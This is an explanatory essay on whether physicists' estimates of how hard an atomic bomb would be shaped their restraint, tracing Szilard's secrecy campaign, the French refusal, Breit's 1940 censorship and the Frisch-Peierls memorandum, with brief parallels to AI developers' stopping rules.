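# How beliefs about the difficulty of reaching dangerous capabilities affect researchers' restraint

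## What difficulty estimates and restraint are, and how one could affect the other

Scientists who might build something dangerous have to guess how hard it will be, and the guess may affect whether they publish, wait, hurry or refuse. In early 1939 Leo Szilard and Enrico Fermi, two refugee physicists in New York, were both unsure whether uranium could make a bomb possible. According to Szilard's reminiscences, printed in *The Intellectual Migration*, both wanted to be conservative, but Szilard took that to mean assuming the worst and keeping the research secret, while Fermi took it to mean playing the possibility down.

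A difficulty estimate is a judgement of whether anyone can build a technology, who could do it, how long it would take, and how much it would cost. Researchers show restraint when they deliberately hold back, whether by withholding results, declining work, slowing down, or stopping when a set condition is met. The question of how difficulty estimates affect restraint arises for any dangerous capability, meaning something a technology can do that could cause mass harm, such as a nuclear explosion or an AI system's ability to carry out major cyberattacks. The history of the atomic bomb is unusually well documented, and following it takes a little physics.

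### The physics of the bomb

Fission happens when a neutron, an uncharged particle found inside atoms, hits a heavy nucleus and splits it. Splitting one nucleus releases very little energy. Ord (2022) estimates in *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* that a useful release of energy is more than twenty orders of magnitude larger than that from a single fission.

A chain reaction closes the gap. When a uranium nucleus splits, it also releases neutrons, which can split other nuclei. Experiments in New York and Paris in March 1939 found about two new neutrons for each one absorbed, according to a US Department of Energy history, OSTI's *Leo Szilard*. The reaction grows exponentially if each fission causes more than one new fission on average, and dies out if it causes fewer. If each fission causes two more, the number of fissions grows from one to over 10²⁴ after eighty doublings,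 which is roughly the number of nuclei in half a kilogram of uranium.

Some neutrons escape through the surface before they hit anything. A bigger lump has less surface for its volume, so it loses a smaller share of them. The reaction therefore needs a minimum amount of fissile material (material that can sustain such a reaction) to keep going, called the critical mass. Between May 1939 and February 1940, Ord recounts, published and private estimates of the critical mass went from tens of tons to a pound or two.

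A uranium bomb requires concentrated uranium-235, which makes up only about 0.7% of natural uranium. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which is chemically identical, so separating the two is very laborious. Separation took about 60% of the budget of the Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme of 1942–1945. The price of a bomb therefore depends on the critical mass multiplied by the cost of separating each kilogram. In 1939 nobody knew either figure well. If each could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, the price could be wrong by a factor of ten thousand.

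A reactor runs a controlled chain reaction. It can use natural uranium if it has a moderator, a material such as graphite (a form of carbon) or heavy water (water containing a heavier form of hydrogen) that slows neutrons down. Slow neutrons are more likely to cause further fission. They don't work in a bomb, because the heat would push the uranium apart before much of it had split. But a reactor also turns some of its uranium-238 into plutonium, a different element that can fuel a bomb and that chemists can separate from the uranium.

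### Four questions in one

"How hard is it?" runs together several questions, and a researcher can be right about one and badly wrong about another.

- Is it possible at all? Fermi at first gave odds of about 10% that fission would release neutrons and so permit a chain reaction.
- How long will it take? The French team under Frédéric Joliot thought in spring 1939 that a bomb was many years off, if it ever came, as Weart, in *Scientists with a secret* (1976), reports.
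- What will it cost? Niels Bohr said in 1939 that it would mean turning the United States into "one huge factory"; the actual programme took about 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year.
- Is it as hard for a rival as for oneself? German physicists measured graphite wrongly and gave it up as a moderator, which made a reactor harder for them than for the Americans.

A researcher can have a fair idea of how large a project must be but very little idea of whether it will work. In October 1939 Szilard (1939), in *The Possibility of a Large-Scale Experiment in the Immediate Future*, told the head of the US government's uranium committee that a first reactor might be a pile about four metres each way, with some 100 metric tons of graphite and 10 to 20 tons of uranium oxide. He added that nobody could yet forecast with any assurance whether it would work.

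The question about rivals is the only one whose answer the researcher's own conduct can change. The Americans had the right figure for graphite and, at Szilard's urging, kept it secret. Weart thinks that publishing it might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord is less sure, because Soviet physicists published accurate measurements of graphite in a prominent American journal and the Germans apparently never noticed. To decide whether secrecy is worthwhile, a scientist has to estimate how hard the work would be for someone without the paper.

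### What counts as restraint

Withholding results is the form of restraint that leaves the best evidence. In February 1940 Szilard finished a paper in which he concluded that a reactor would quite probably work, and he asked the *Physical Review* to delay printing it. Weart distinguishes this from an older habit that looks much like it from outside but has nothing to do with danger. Scientists have always held back results until they were ready to publish, so that nobody could use a hint to get ahead of them.

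Cases of researchers refusing to pursue a line of work are harder to find in the archives. Otto Frisch, whose calculations with Rudolf Peierls started the British bomb project, later said that people often asked him why he hadn't abandoned the work immediately and told nobody. If he had, there might well be no record of it.

Slowing down is a milder course, and it appeals because it postpones the final choice. *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) models people who learn about a technology both by developing it and by waiting. Development is risky because they cannot undo it, but they are impatient and would rather not wait. Going slower today has option value because they can still halt tomorrow if by then the technology looks too dangerous to take further.

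Conditional stopping means carrying on until some stated condition arises. In 1942 Edward Teller, a physicist in the American programme, raised the possibility that a nuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere. Arthur Compton, one of the programme's leaders, recalled thinking it would be better to accept Nazi rule than to take any chance of that. Further calculations persuaded the group that this could not happen, and they continued. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes a similar rule for developers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), which is AI that matches people across most intellectual work. Each developer has a capability frontier, the level it has reached so far, and a safety range, the level it can develop or deploy safely. The rule requires it to stop whenever the frontier is about to pass the range.

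Such a rule depends heavily on the difficulty estimate, because a developer has to anticipate when the condition will be met. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues for halting early because the field cannot reliably predict when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities, so a developer that waits for a sign of them may already have trained the dangerous system.

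A technology can also go unbuilt without anyone holding back. Weavers worked for five thousand years before the flying shuttle appeared in 1733, apparently because nobody had seen the opportunity. Matthijs Maas gives this example in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022), where he defines technological restraint as a decision to refrain indefinitely from developing, or at least deploying, a technology. This narrow definition would exclude a deliberate delay until publication is safe, which is what Szilard wanted.

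AI Impacts' *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* instead looks for cases in which someone could expect substantial value from a technology but gave it up because of downsides that would not directly affect them. This excludes people who could not build the technology or did not want to. It also excludes Compton, because a burning atmosphere would have killed him too.

Maas warns that people looking back often mistake real restraint for a judgement that the technology would never have worked. Sometimes researchers did stop because they judged that it wouldn't work, and then the word restraint does not apply. For example, an American team that had given up on plutonium because the bomb design looked too difficult would have been acting out of discouragement rather than scruples.

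Someone who believes a weapon is impossible to build cannot show restraint by not building it, so restraint will appear mostly among people who think the weapon feasible. Anyone counting cases will therefore see some association between difficulty estimates and restraint that comes only from how restraint is defined.

### How an estimate could change conduct

There are at least six candidate routes, and they do not all point the same way.

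- A distant danger seems to need no caution. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts and found that 42% agreed that AGI is "too far away to be worth worrying about".
- A near danger prompts caution. Szilard began asking other physicists for secrecy within weeks of hearing about fission.
- A near danger prompts a race. Frisch's answer to the people who asked why he had gone on was that the idea was reasonably obvious, and some German scientists had very probably had it too. Governments respond in the same way to proof that a thing works: the Soviet Union scaled up its bomb programme immediately after Hiroshima.
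- A hard problem spares people a decision. A physicist who is sure that no bomb can be ready before the war ends can do reactor research for the government and never settle whether to hand it a weapon.
- A solved problem removes a convenient reason to refuse. It is easier to tell a government that a weapon will not work than that it is wrong. Once a colleague finds a design that does work, only the moral objection remains, and some people may find that they did not hold it very firmly.
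- Interests shape the estimate itself. The physicists who checked whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere did so in secret, with no outside review, while working on a weapon that would greatly benefit their country. Ord thinks this left them open to motivated thinking, even though they reached the right answer.

In the last of these, the wish to go on or to stop comes before the estimate. The second and third have opposite effects on restraint. If believing that a danger is near makes half the researchers in a field more careful and the other half faster, a study of the whole field may find no average effect even though both effects are strong.

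### What would show that the estimate was the cause

An estimate can have caused restraint only if it came first. The researchers' conduct should then change when the estimate changes. Other possible causes of the conduct, chiefly war, money and orders from superiors, also have to stay constant over that period, or vary in a way that lets their effects be distinguished from the estimate's.

Surveys rarely meet these conditions. In Field's survey, AI safety researchers agreed much less than academics that AGI is too distant to worry about, averaging 1.86 on a five-point scale against 3.18. This belief was also closely correlated with other beliefs about AI risk. People who expect AGI soon may go into safety work, or the work and their colleagues may teach them to expect it. The survey measured each person's background and views only once, so its results can't show whether the expectation or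 the work came first. The sample was also small. About one in ten of the people Field emailed replied, and only 9% of those who replied were safety researchers.

An experiment could do better by giving people different estimates at random. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) describes one that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang ran with 2,440 American adults in March 2024. Three groups read that AI able to replace workers in many professions would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and a control group read no date. The dates barely changed support for government responses such as retraining, and only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about losing jobs. This is weak evidence against the idea that a nearer date by itself makes people want precautions, because the dates hardly shifted people's own expectations of when jobs would be lost. The subjects were also members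 of the public giving opinions about unemployment, and researchers deciding what to do about their own dangerous work may behave quite differently.

In cases like Leo Szilard's, the evidence is mostly letters and dates, and occasionally it is very good. In the mid-1930s Szilard patented his ideas for a chain reaction and persuaded the British government to keep the patent secret. On 21 December 1938, having failed to find an element that would sustain a chain reaction, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw the patent. He learned of fission in January, and on 26 January he sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal. He had been convinced that war was coming since the Munich crisis the previous autumn, before he gave up the patent. His estimate of how hard a chain reaction would be to achieve changed between the two messages. Cancelling the withdrawal required little sacrifice and he was an unusually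 worried man, but it is hard to explain the sequence any other way.

In most cases, it is harder to tell whether beliefs about difficulty affected restraint. When Szilard tried to interest leading British physicists in secrecy in the 1930s, they thought his chain reaction unworkable, suspected him of wanting money from his patents, and found the idea of scientific secrecy alien. Any one of these would explain their lack of interest. Ernest Lawrence, the Berkeley physicist, agreed to the censorship of American fission papers in the summer of 1940 and wrote that he would have opposed it six months earlier. The reason he gave was that the country was now, in many respects, "essentially on a war basis". But important results on the feasibility of reactors and bombs had also come in during those six months, so the timing would also fit well with a change in beliefs about difficulty.

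## The dispute over keeping fission research secret, 1933–1940

Szilard began worrying about atomic bombs five years before anyone knew a way to make one. In 1933, soon after fleeing the Nazis to England, he realised that a chain reaction would be possible if some element gave off two neutrons whenever one neutron struck it. *Nuclear Fission* (Badash, Hodes and Tiddens, 1986) records that in the same year Ernest Rutherford, the world's leading nuclear physicist, called talk of using atomic energy "moonshine". When Szilard took out a secret patent in 1934, he told the British government there was a small but real chance of making explosives many thousands of times more powerful than ordinary bombs.

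Historians interpret Szilard's patent differently. Weart describes it as the only way a scientist then had to restrict what others did with his work. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, told Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that Szilard wanted British military experts to examine the idea and pay for research, and never thought a patent would stop the Germans. If Wellerstein is right, Szilard was partly asking for a weapons project, and only the secrecy counts as restraint.

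In 1935, Szilard suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that nuclear physicists in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries should share results in the dangerous area only with each other. He also predicted, correctly, that many people would think it premature to act "until it will be too late to take any action".

The leading British physicists were not interested, and they were right about the physics. Szilard had no working reaction, and his patent covered what would follow if somebody found one. Wellerstein told Grace that some of the reactions Szilard imagined would have released no energy, while others relied on particles that do not hold together. On the evidence of 1935, there was little to keep secret. But the British were judging only the reactions Szilard had proposed, and people who are right about every known route to a technology can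 still be badly wrong about the technology. Ord notes that Fermi's team in Italy had been splitting uranium since 1934 but thought they were making heavier elements.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Szilard had given up the search by December 1938. A few weeks later Eugene Wigner, a Hungarian physicist at Princeton, told him about fission, and Szilard saw at once that the fragments ought to release neutrons. He wanted to reach Fermi and Joliot, the two people most likely to have the same thought, but he caught a cold and spent a week or more in bed. By the time he recovered, Fermi had already discussed a chain reaction at a private meeting in Washington. Once fission was known, the idea of a chain reaction was easy to reach. Ord writes that Fermi, Joliot and Robert Oppenheimer all reached it independently within about a week.

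Szilard asked Isidor Rabi, another physicist at Columbia University, to tell Fermi that fission research ought to stay secret. Rabi reported that Fermi had answered "Nuts!", and he and Szilard went to Fermi's office to ask why. Fermi said there was a remote possibility that fission released neutrons, which could make a chain reaction possible. Rabi asked what he meant by remote, and Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi objected that ten per cent is not remote when you may die of it, and said he would get excited if he had pneumonia and a doctor gave him those odds of dying.

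All of this comes from Szilard, who recorded it on tape long afterwards. *America 1938 through November 1940* is a transcript of the tapes, *The Intellectual Migration* prints an edited version, and Weart quotes from the printed version, so the three are not independent sources. Fermi's figure of ten per cent was for a chain reaction, and a bomb would require a good deal more than a chain reaction.

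If the story is accurate, Rabi accepted Fermi's estimate and disagreed only about how to act on it. Szilard and Fermi disagreed about the estimate as well as about how large a chance of disaster justifies breaking with scientific custom. Szilard thought it very likely that fission released neutrons when Fermi was giving it one chance in ten, and Byers (2002), in *Fermi and Szilard*, describes Fermi as sceptical of a bomb that Szilard believed possible. Szilard somewhat understates this difference in a later recollection, quoted by Byers, that they rarely disagreed about science and constantly disagreed about "principles of action in the face of the approaching war".

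### The attempted pact of spring 1939

Szilard wrote to Joliot in Paris on 2 February. Joliot (1937) had earlier offered Szilard the use of his laboratory for an experiment. Szilard told him that if fission released more than one neutron, someone might be able to build extremely dangerous bombs, and that physicists in New York were discussing whether to stop publishing on the subject. They all hoped fission would release too few neutrons for this to be a worry. Szilard asked for no commitment and promised to cable if the Americans took definite steps.

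Two days later Fermi also wrote to Joliot. He mentioned his own fission research and asked for help for another Italian refugee, but did not mention secrecy. Weeks passed without a cable. Lew Kowarski, who worked with Joliot and Hans Halban, testified in 1967 that they "simply published," assuming the Americans had dropped the idea.

Meanwhile Szilard had borrowed $2,000 from an inventor friend to rent a gram of radium as a neutron source. On 3 March he and Walter Zinn needed only an afternoon to detect neutrons from fission. Fermi's group also detected them, using a different method. Their estimate of about two neutrons per fission made a chain reaction look only barely possible, since some neutrons would always be lost. German troops occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia on 15 March, and the next day the Columbia physicists sent their papers to the *Physical Review*.

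Three days after that, Szilard and Edward Teller pressed Fermi to hold the papers back. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would go along with the majority, and he arranged for the journal to wait. Then they learned that Joliot's group had reported neutrons from fission in *Nature*, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the important figure, the number of neutrons per fission. He argued that if Columbia withheld its results, Joliot would eventually have to do the same, because Columbia could read his results while he could not read theirs. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of the physics department.

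While Pegram deliberated, Szilard's friends tried to build the pact. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian physicist, cabled Halban with a plan that would let physicists keep credit for their discoveries. They would send papers to journals as usual, the journals would delay printing, and laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts. Weisskopf also cabled Patrick Blackett, a leading British physicist, explaining that there was a "remote but not negligible" chance of grave misuse in Europe. Fermi had reportedly used the same word, remote, to dismiss the idea of secrecy, but Weisskopf was asking physicists to hold back even if they thought a bomb was unlikely.

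Many of them agreed. Blackett and John Cockcroft promised British support, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington promised to withhold future papers. Even Niels Bohr joined, though he had serious doubts. The positions that Weart and Szilard describe were roughly these:

| Physicist | View of a bomb, spring 1939 | What he did |
|---|---|---|
| Szilard | Possible, and dangerous enough to assume it would work | Pressed for secrecy and organised the pact |
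| Teller | Unrecorded in Szilard's account of the March meeting | Voted with Szilard |
| Fermi | A remote prospect | Favoured publishing, accepted a delay, then favoured publishing again |
| Bohr | Very doubtful that fission could cause a devastating explosion | Joined the pact and drafted a letter asking his Copenhagen institute to hold back results, but apparently did not post it at once |
| Joliot, Halban and Kowarski | Many years away, if it ever came | Refused and published |

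Bohr's case suggests that doubt about the bomb was not enough to make a physicist refuse secrecy. He doubted it about as much as the French did, and he also thought that physicists could not keep important results from military experts, yet he agreed to secrecy. Fermi also agreed for a while. But Bohr only had to write a letter to join, while Joliot's group would have had to give up their lead in a field they hoped to turn into an industry.

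### Why the French refused

The French team were right to be pessimistic about the bomb they had in mind, a mass of many tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating a useful quantity of uranium-235. The team expected industrial power from reactors much sooner than a bomb. This expectation mattered as much as their pessimism about bombs, because they needed money to develop reactors and feared that they would struggle to raise it if others published first. Secrecy therefore seemed less useful for preventing a bomb and more harmful to their work on reactors.

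Joliot's team later recalled other reasons too. Joliot believed in the international fellowship of scientists and had little sympathy with secrecy. As far as the team knew, only two refugees on the fringes of Columbia were behind this unprecedented pact, and they could hardly believe that everyone would stick to it. Weart thinks the team might have found it more plausible if Fermi, Bohr or a leading American had written to them. They also thought manuscripts circulating among four countries would reach Germany and the Soviet Union anyway.

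A journalist's mistake hurt the effort to keep the research secret. The Carnegie group had seen neutrons that appear some seconds after fission, too few to sustain a chain reaction. The news agency Science Service confused these with the neutrons that the French had found, and reported that the French had confirmed the American result. Around 5 April the French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because the American press already had the story. Szilard replied that the Carnegie neutrons were a different and harmless matter and that the group had since promised to cooperate. Joliot answered that he had studied the question and thought they should publish now.

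On 19 April Joliot explained himself in a letter to Szilard. He wrote that his only reasons were that other people were working on the problem and that scientific journals and newspapers had already described fission's potential as a source of energy. He accepted a pact in principle, provided that it covered every laboratory able to work on the question.

Joliot would hardly have told a rival that he was worried about priority or funding, so it means little that his letter mentions neither. It is more significant that he expressed no doubt about the bomb there, since "this is decades away" would have been a respectable reason to refuse. He even told Szilard that he had been among the first to understand his concerns. The expectation that secrecy would fail, however, appears in the cable, the letter and the later recollections. Smyth, in *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*,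 the official American account of the bomb project, also blames a leak, a letter sent to the *Physical Review* before all the Americans had joined the agreement. Doubt about the bomb probably made refusing easier, but the evidence that it decided the matter is weak.

The French, like Fermi, also wrongly assumed that laboratories everywhere were looking for these neutrons. Weart found that only Columbia was running a similar experiment, because the work required a strong radioactive source, some ingenuity, and an interest in chain reactions that few people had. Because the French overestimated how easily others could repeat their work, silence seemed pointless to them, even though the two laboratories could have kept most of the secret between them.

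Pegram made a similar mistake when he decided that secrecy was hopeless without knowing how many people had already agreed to it. According to Szilard, Rabi had learned that Maurice Goldhaber, a physicist in Illinois, knew about the Columbia results, and had concluded that the news was out. But Goldhaber knew only because Szilard had written to him, and had promised to keep quiet. By then Rabi, who in January had been alarmed by a ten per cent chance of a chain reaction, was advising Szilard to give in because everyone else in the Columbia group wanted to publish.

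### What the French paper set off

On 22 April, *Nature* published an estimate by Joliot's group in France that each fission released between three and four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5, so their estimate made a chain reaction look easier than it was, whereas the Columbia estimate had made it look harder.

Physicists in several countries reacted quickly. In Britain George Thomson decided to warn his government and began experimenting with uranium. In Germany Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. Ord reports that German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April and that a secret project in the War Office followed immediately. News of the French work may also have prompted Igor Kurchatov and others to write to the Soviet Academy of Sciences, though Weart is less certain of this.

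This is good evidence that revising an estimate of difficulty can change how researchers act. The paper changed what physicists thought feasible, and within weeks some of them had approached their governments. But the official attention they sought led to research programmes.

It is harder to say whether the pact would have prevented this. Weart thinks it nearly succeeded. Ord found that several physicists thought of the chain reaction within a week, which suggests that secrecy could never have contained the idea. But secrecy might still have delayed the measurement that persuaded people to take the idea seriously, since only two groups could make it. Szilard had not given up, and in July he wrote to Joliot that nobody had yet raised the really dangerous questions and that physicists might still establish "a sort of second line of defense".

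The American work went slowly for the rest of 1939, though not out of restraint. Badash and colleagues conclude that nuclear physicists at the time thought a weapon too distant to consider carefully, and supposed that if anyone made one, it would be the next generation. Szilard recalled that nobody in the United States ran an experiment aimed at a chain reaction in natural uranium between the end of June 1939 and the spring of 1940. The government had promised money for graphite but had not delivered it, and Fermi, who saw no reason to hurry, turned to cosmic rays.

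### How censorship succeeded in 1940

By the end of 1939 scientists in Britain, France and Germany were withholding papers on fission and anything else remotely military, while scientists in the United States, the Soviet Union and other neutral countries went on publishing almost freely. The obvious explanation is that Britain, France and Germany were at war. Differences in knowledge about uranium can't easily explain the contrast, because physicists in both groups of countries had been reading the same journals until that autumn.

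In America, Szilard tried to hold back papers one at a time, starting with his own study of reactors, which he asked the *Physical Review* to delay in February 1940. A new French paper on uranium and water had convinced him that a reactor using graphite instead of water would work. By his account in *The Intellectual Migration*, he also suggested to Albert Einstein that they tell the government he would publish his paper unless it asked him not to and took some action on uranium. He was therefore withholding the paper as too dangerous while also using the threat of publishing it to speed up the research.

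Officials gave him little help. He told the government's uranium committee that young physicists who gave up publishing were making a sacrifice and that a special fund might compensate them. At a meeting on 27 April, Admiral Harold Bowen suggested that the scientists censor themselves as they thought necessary.

Around the same time, Fermi and his student Herbert Anderson finished measuring how readily carbon absorbs neutrons. It absorbs very few, so graphite could serve as the moderator in a reactor. Szilard suggested keeping the figure secret. He recalled that Fermi thought the idea absurd and "really lost his temper," giving way only when Pegram asked him to. Fermi had just obtained the best evidence so far that a reactor was feasible, yet he was as opposed to secrecy as he had been in January 1939. He may still have thought a bomb remote, but his opposition seems to have rested much more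 on principle than on any estimate of how feasible a bomb was.

In late May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper predicting that a reactor would produce a fissionable element, now called plutonium. Without realising it, Turner had described the easiest route to a bomb. Szilard replied at once that his own paper was secret, implying that an official scheme for withholding papers was already under way. No such scheme existed yet, but Turner asked the journal to delay his paper.

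Szilard could not catch every sensitive paper. On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley, who had observed the first step of the process that Turner had predicted but had not realized how it related to fission. Physicists who understood the connection protested, some of them from Britain.

By then Gregory Breit, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin, was setting up a proper system for controlling publication. He had recently joined the National Academy of Sciences, and he proposed the controls through a committee of its research arm, the National Research Council. He then wrote to journal editors on his own initiative. When editors had doubts about a paper, they sent it to Breit, who mailed it to a small group that included Pegram, Wigner and the chemist Harold Urey. The group let harmless papers through and restricted the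 rest to a limited number of researchers. Breit promised to publish the restricted papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. The scheme was voluntary, and within weeks it covered all American fission research.

Much of Breit's plan resembled the one that failed in 1939, which also used journals to protect priority, but circumstances now favoured him. He had the backing of the National Academy, which Szilard never had. He worked through a few editors, so he did not need a separate promise from every laboratory. Americans who kept quiet also no longer risked a competitor in Paris publishing first, because the French had stopped publishing when the war came. This last change may have mattered most, since both sides had worried about being scooped in 1939. Smyth adds that war work soon absorbed most American physicists, leaving them few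 papers to submit.

### Had the estimates changed, or only the war?

Ernest Lawrence attributed his change of mind to the war in a letter to Breit, written while German troops were pursuing what remained of the French army. But the substantial scientific results of the previous six months might also explain the change. Physicists had established that slow neutrons split only uranium-235, Fermi and Anderson had their carbon result, and Turner had identified the route to plutonium. In Britain, Frisch and Peierls had calculated that a bomb might need very little uranium-235.

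There are still good reasons to take Lawrence at his word. McMillan and Abelson, who also worked at Berkeley, published a vital clue to plutonium that June because they had not connected it with fission. If Lawrence had recently come to think a bomb was near, somebody there would probably have stopped them. Breit's group also belonged to a wider committee that controlled publication in every field of possible military interest, although fission was the main reason for creating that committee.

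Americans had not become much more confident that a bomb was practical either. Wellerstein told Grace that by about 1941 the official American conclusion was that reactors were probably feasible but bombs were probably too difficult to be worth the effort. If so, American physicists accepted censorship of fission research about a year before their government's advisers thought a bomb was worth attempting.

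Breit may have been an exception. Weart writes that long conversations with Szilard and Wigner had alerted him to the problem, and places his proposal around the beginning of June. Smyth dates it to a meeting in April, before Germany attacked France. If Smyth is right, the collapse of France cannot have prompted the proposal, though it could still explain why editors and colleagues agreed so readily. It seems likely that a few people who took the bomb seriously designed the censorship, and that the war persuaded everyone else to accept it.

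### How much the secrecy mattered

Weart makes his strongest claim about Fermi and Anderson's carbon measurement, which could have corrected the German error about graphite. That error left the Germans dependent on heavy water, and they never obtained enough of it. The measurement could also have helped the British, who followed the refugee French team in preferring heavy water and thought carbon an unlikely choice. Keeping the result in America therefore disadvantaged people whom Szilard would have been glad to help.

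Weart's claim holds only if German physicists would have read the American figure and trusted it over their own. A paper with Fermi's name on it would have been hard to overlook, but they might not have believed it.

Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a 2015 case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which hoped to learn from his example about preparing for advanced AI. According to MIRI's summary of her findings, *New report*, Szilard's 1934 patent neither kept nuclear technology secret nor interested the military, but his later efforts did keep many sensitive results out of print. Grace thinks these later efforts probably slowed the German project on average across the ways events might have gone. They may have made little difference in practice, because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. MIRI cautions that nobody had separately vetted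 these conclusions.

Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered most for the institutions that grew out of it. Individual physicists first censored themselves. The journals then took over the task, followed by a civilian government agency and, by 1943, the US Army. The people who set up the early stages expected the secrecy to be temporary, and even the military planners thought most of it would end soon after the war.

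## How a small critical mass led scientists to build first

Early in 1940, while Szilard was trying to keep American papers out of print, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that a bomb might need only about a pound of uranium-235. The result alarmed them so much that, without being asked, they kept it secret from everyone except the British government. They also saw it as a reason for the government to start building a bomb.

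### From tons to a pound

The first published estimate of the critical mass had been much more comforting. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot's in Paris, put it at 44 tons, or 13 tons with a surrounding layer to reflect escaping neutrons back inside. Ord gives these as masses of uranium-235, but Perrin's calculation was for the oxide of ordinary uranium. According to the Linda Hall Library, the general view was that a chain reaction would take tons of uranium, which nobody had, so there was no danger of anyone building a bomb.

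Frisch and Peierls calculated a far smaller critical mass mainly because they considered pure uranium-235 instead of ordinary uranium. Almost all the nuclei in ordinary uranium are uranium-238, which usually slows a fast neutron or absorbs it without splitting. Neutrons of any speed can split uranium-235, so fast neutrons can sustain the reaction in the pure isotope, making it quick enough for an explosion.

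Peierls had also improved on Perrin's mathematics, but the figure came down because he and Frisch overestimated how readily fast neutrons split uranium-235. Nobody had measured this in 1940, so they estimated it from theory, and their value was roughly eight times too high. It gave them a critical mass of about 0.6 kg, while the accepted figure today is about 45 kg for a bare sphere. In *Rudolf Peierls’ 1939 Analysis of Critical Conditions in Neutron Multiplication*, Reed put modern measurements into Peierls's formulas and found that they would overstate the critical mass by only about 14%.

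*Comments on the Frisch-Peierls Estimate of the Critical Mass* (2024) describes the result as a gross underestimate but defends the guess as reasonable for its time. *Revisiting the Frisch–Peierls Memorandum* (2024) judges the physics fundamentally sound. Frisch and Peierls were right that an aeroplane could carry enough uranium-235 for a bomb, even though their estimate of the critical mass was about seventy-five times too low.

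### The paper Peierls thought harmless

Peierls already had the formulas because he had published them a few months earlier. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Sir Rudolf Peierls's Interview*, which the historian Martin Sherwin recorded in 1979, he said he had hesitated to publish them because they concerned "a dangerous topic". Then Niels Bohr and John Wheeler published their theory of fission, which attributed most of the fission in ordinary uranium to the rare uranium-235. Frisch explained to Peierls that this made a fast chain reaction impractical, and a slow one would stop before it got very far. Peierls decided he had no reason not to publish.

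The dates don't quite fit this account. Reed reports that the journal received Peierls's paper on 14 June 1939, eleven weeks before Bohr and Wheeler's appeared on 1 September. Their paper can't have persuaded him to submit his own, though it could have persuaded him to let it be printed in October. Forty years later, he may also have been thinking of a shorter note from February 1939, in which Bohr had already suggested that uranium-235 was responsible for fission by slow neutrons.

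If the substance of the recollection is right, Peierls was ready to consider withholding the paper, but his conclusion that a bomb was impractical removed a reason to do so, and he published. He told Sherwin he didn't know what he would have done if he had seen realistic implications in it. Reed also wonders what he would have done, and points out that Peierls had put no numbers into his formulas because he lacked reliable measurements. Like the British physicists who dismissed Szilard in 1935, Peierls reasoned correctly about the case he had in mind, which was ordinary uranium.

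Frisch then asked a question that nobody at Birmingham had thought worth asking. According to the University of Birmingham, he said, "Suppose someone gave you a quantity of pure 235 isotope of uranium". Peierls remembered this as "a sort of science fiction situation", because laboratories were proud of separating isotopes by the microgram or milligram. But he had the formula, Bohr and Wheeler's theory suggested which values to put in it, and the answer amazed both men.

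### From "easy for us" to "easy for them"

Frisch later defended himself by saying that the idea was obvious enough for some Germans to have had it too. The full argument is that he and Peierls had reached the idea quickly from published work, so German physicists, who could read the same work, would reach it too and would then be building a bomb. On this reasoning, Britain had to build one.

The two men were less sure of this in 1940 than Frisch's later "very probably" suggests. Frisch and Peierls (1940), in *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum, March 1940*, admitted that they had no information that anyone else had thought of the weapon, but considered it "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing it, since all the theoretical data were in print. They then wrote that quite possibly nobody in Germany had yet realised what separating the isotopes would make possible, and that any rumour might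 set a German scientist thinking. They asked for a bomb to be built in case Germany was already developing one, and for secrecy in case the Germans had not yet had the idea.

Their evidence concerned Germany's capabilities. Klaus Clusius, a professor in Munich, had invented the best method of separating isotopes, and Germany controlled the uranium mines in Czechoslovakia. They had no evidence that anyone there was using either for a bomb. To look for such evidence, they suggested finding out where Clusius was, what the mines were producing, and whether Germany had recently bought uranium abroad.

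Their own experience also gave some evidence that the idea was not obvious. Peierls had published a theory of the critical mass and still needed Frisch to ask about pure uranium-235. Ord reports that the Americans did not consider a fast-neutron bomb for two years, until the British told them about it, and that the Germans seem never to have considered one. Ord found only one other team, the Soviet one, that definitely worked out the need for fast neutrons. Peierls told Sherwin it was unclear whether the Germans had ever asked the right question. He explained that people don't tend to ask what a pure isotope would do, or what a large separation plant would cost, until they know how powerful the result would be.

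Frisch and Peierls believed that no shelter could protect a city and that the only effective reply was a counter-threat with a similar bomb, so even a modest chance of a German monopoly would have worried them. But their low estimate of the difficulty made that chance look larger. They thought a separation plant might be too small to attract attention, and that in the best circumstances it could produce enough uranium within several months. If so, Germany could have a bomb before anybody noticed, and Britain would be too late if it waited for proof. The plants that America eventually built for uranium-235 cost at least $870 million. If Frisch and Peierls had expected anything like that, they would have had good reason to think a German project would be slow and hard to hide.

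Frisch and Peierls also had moral doubts, warning that a bomb could probably not be used without killing large numbers of civilians, which "may make it unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They still wanted production to begin as rapidly as possible, even if Britain never meant to attack with the bomb. Because they estimated a small critical mass, their caution took the form of secrecy and deterrence, neither of which required them to stop.

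### From the memorandum to the Manhattan Project

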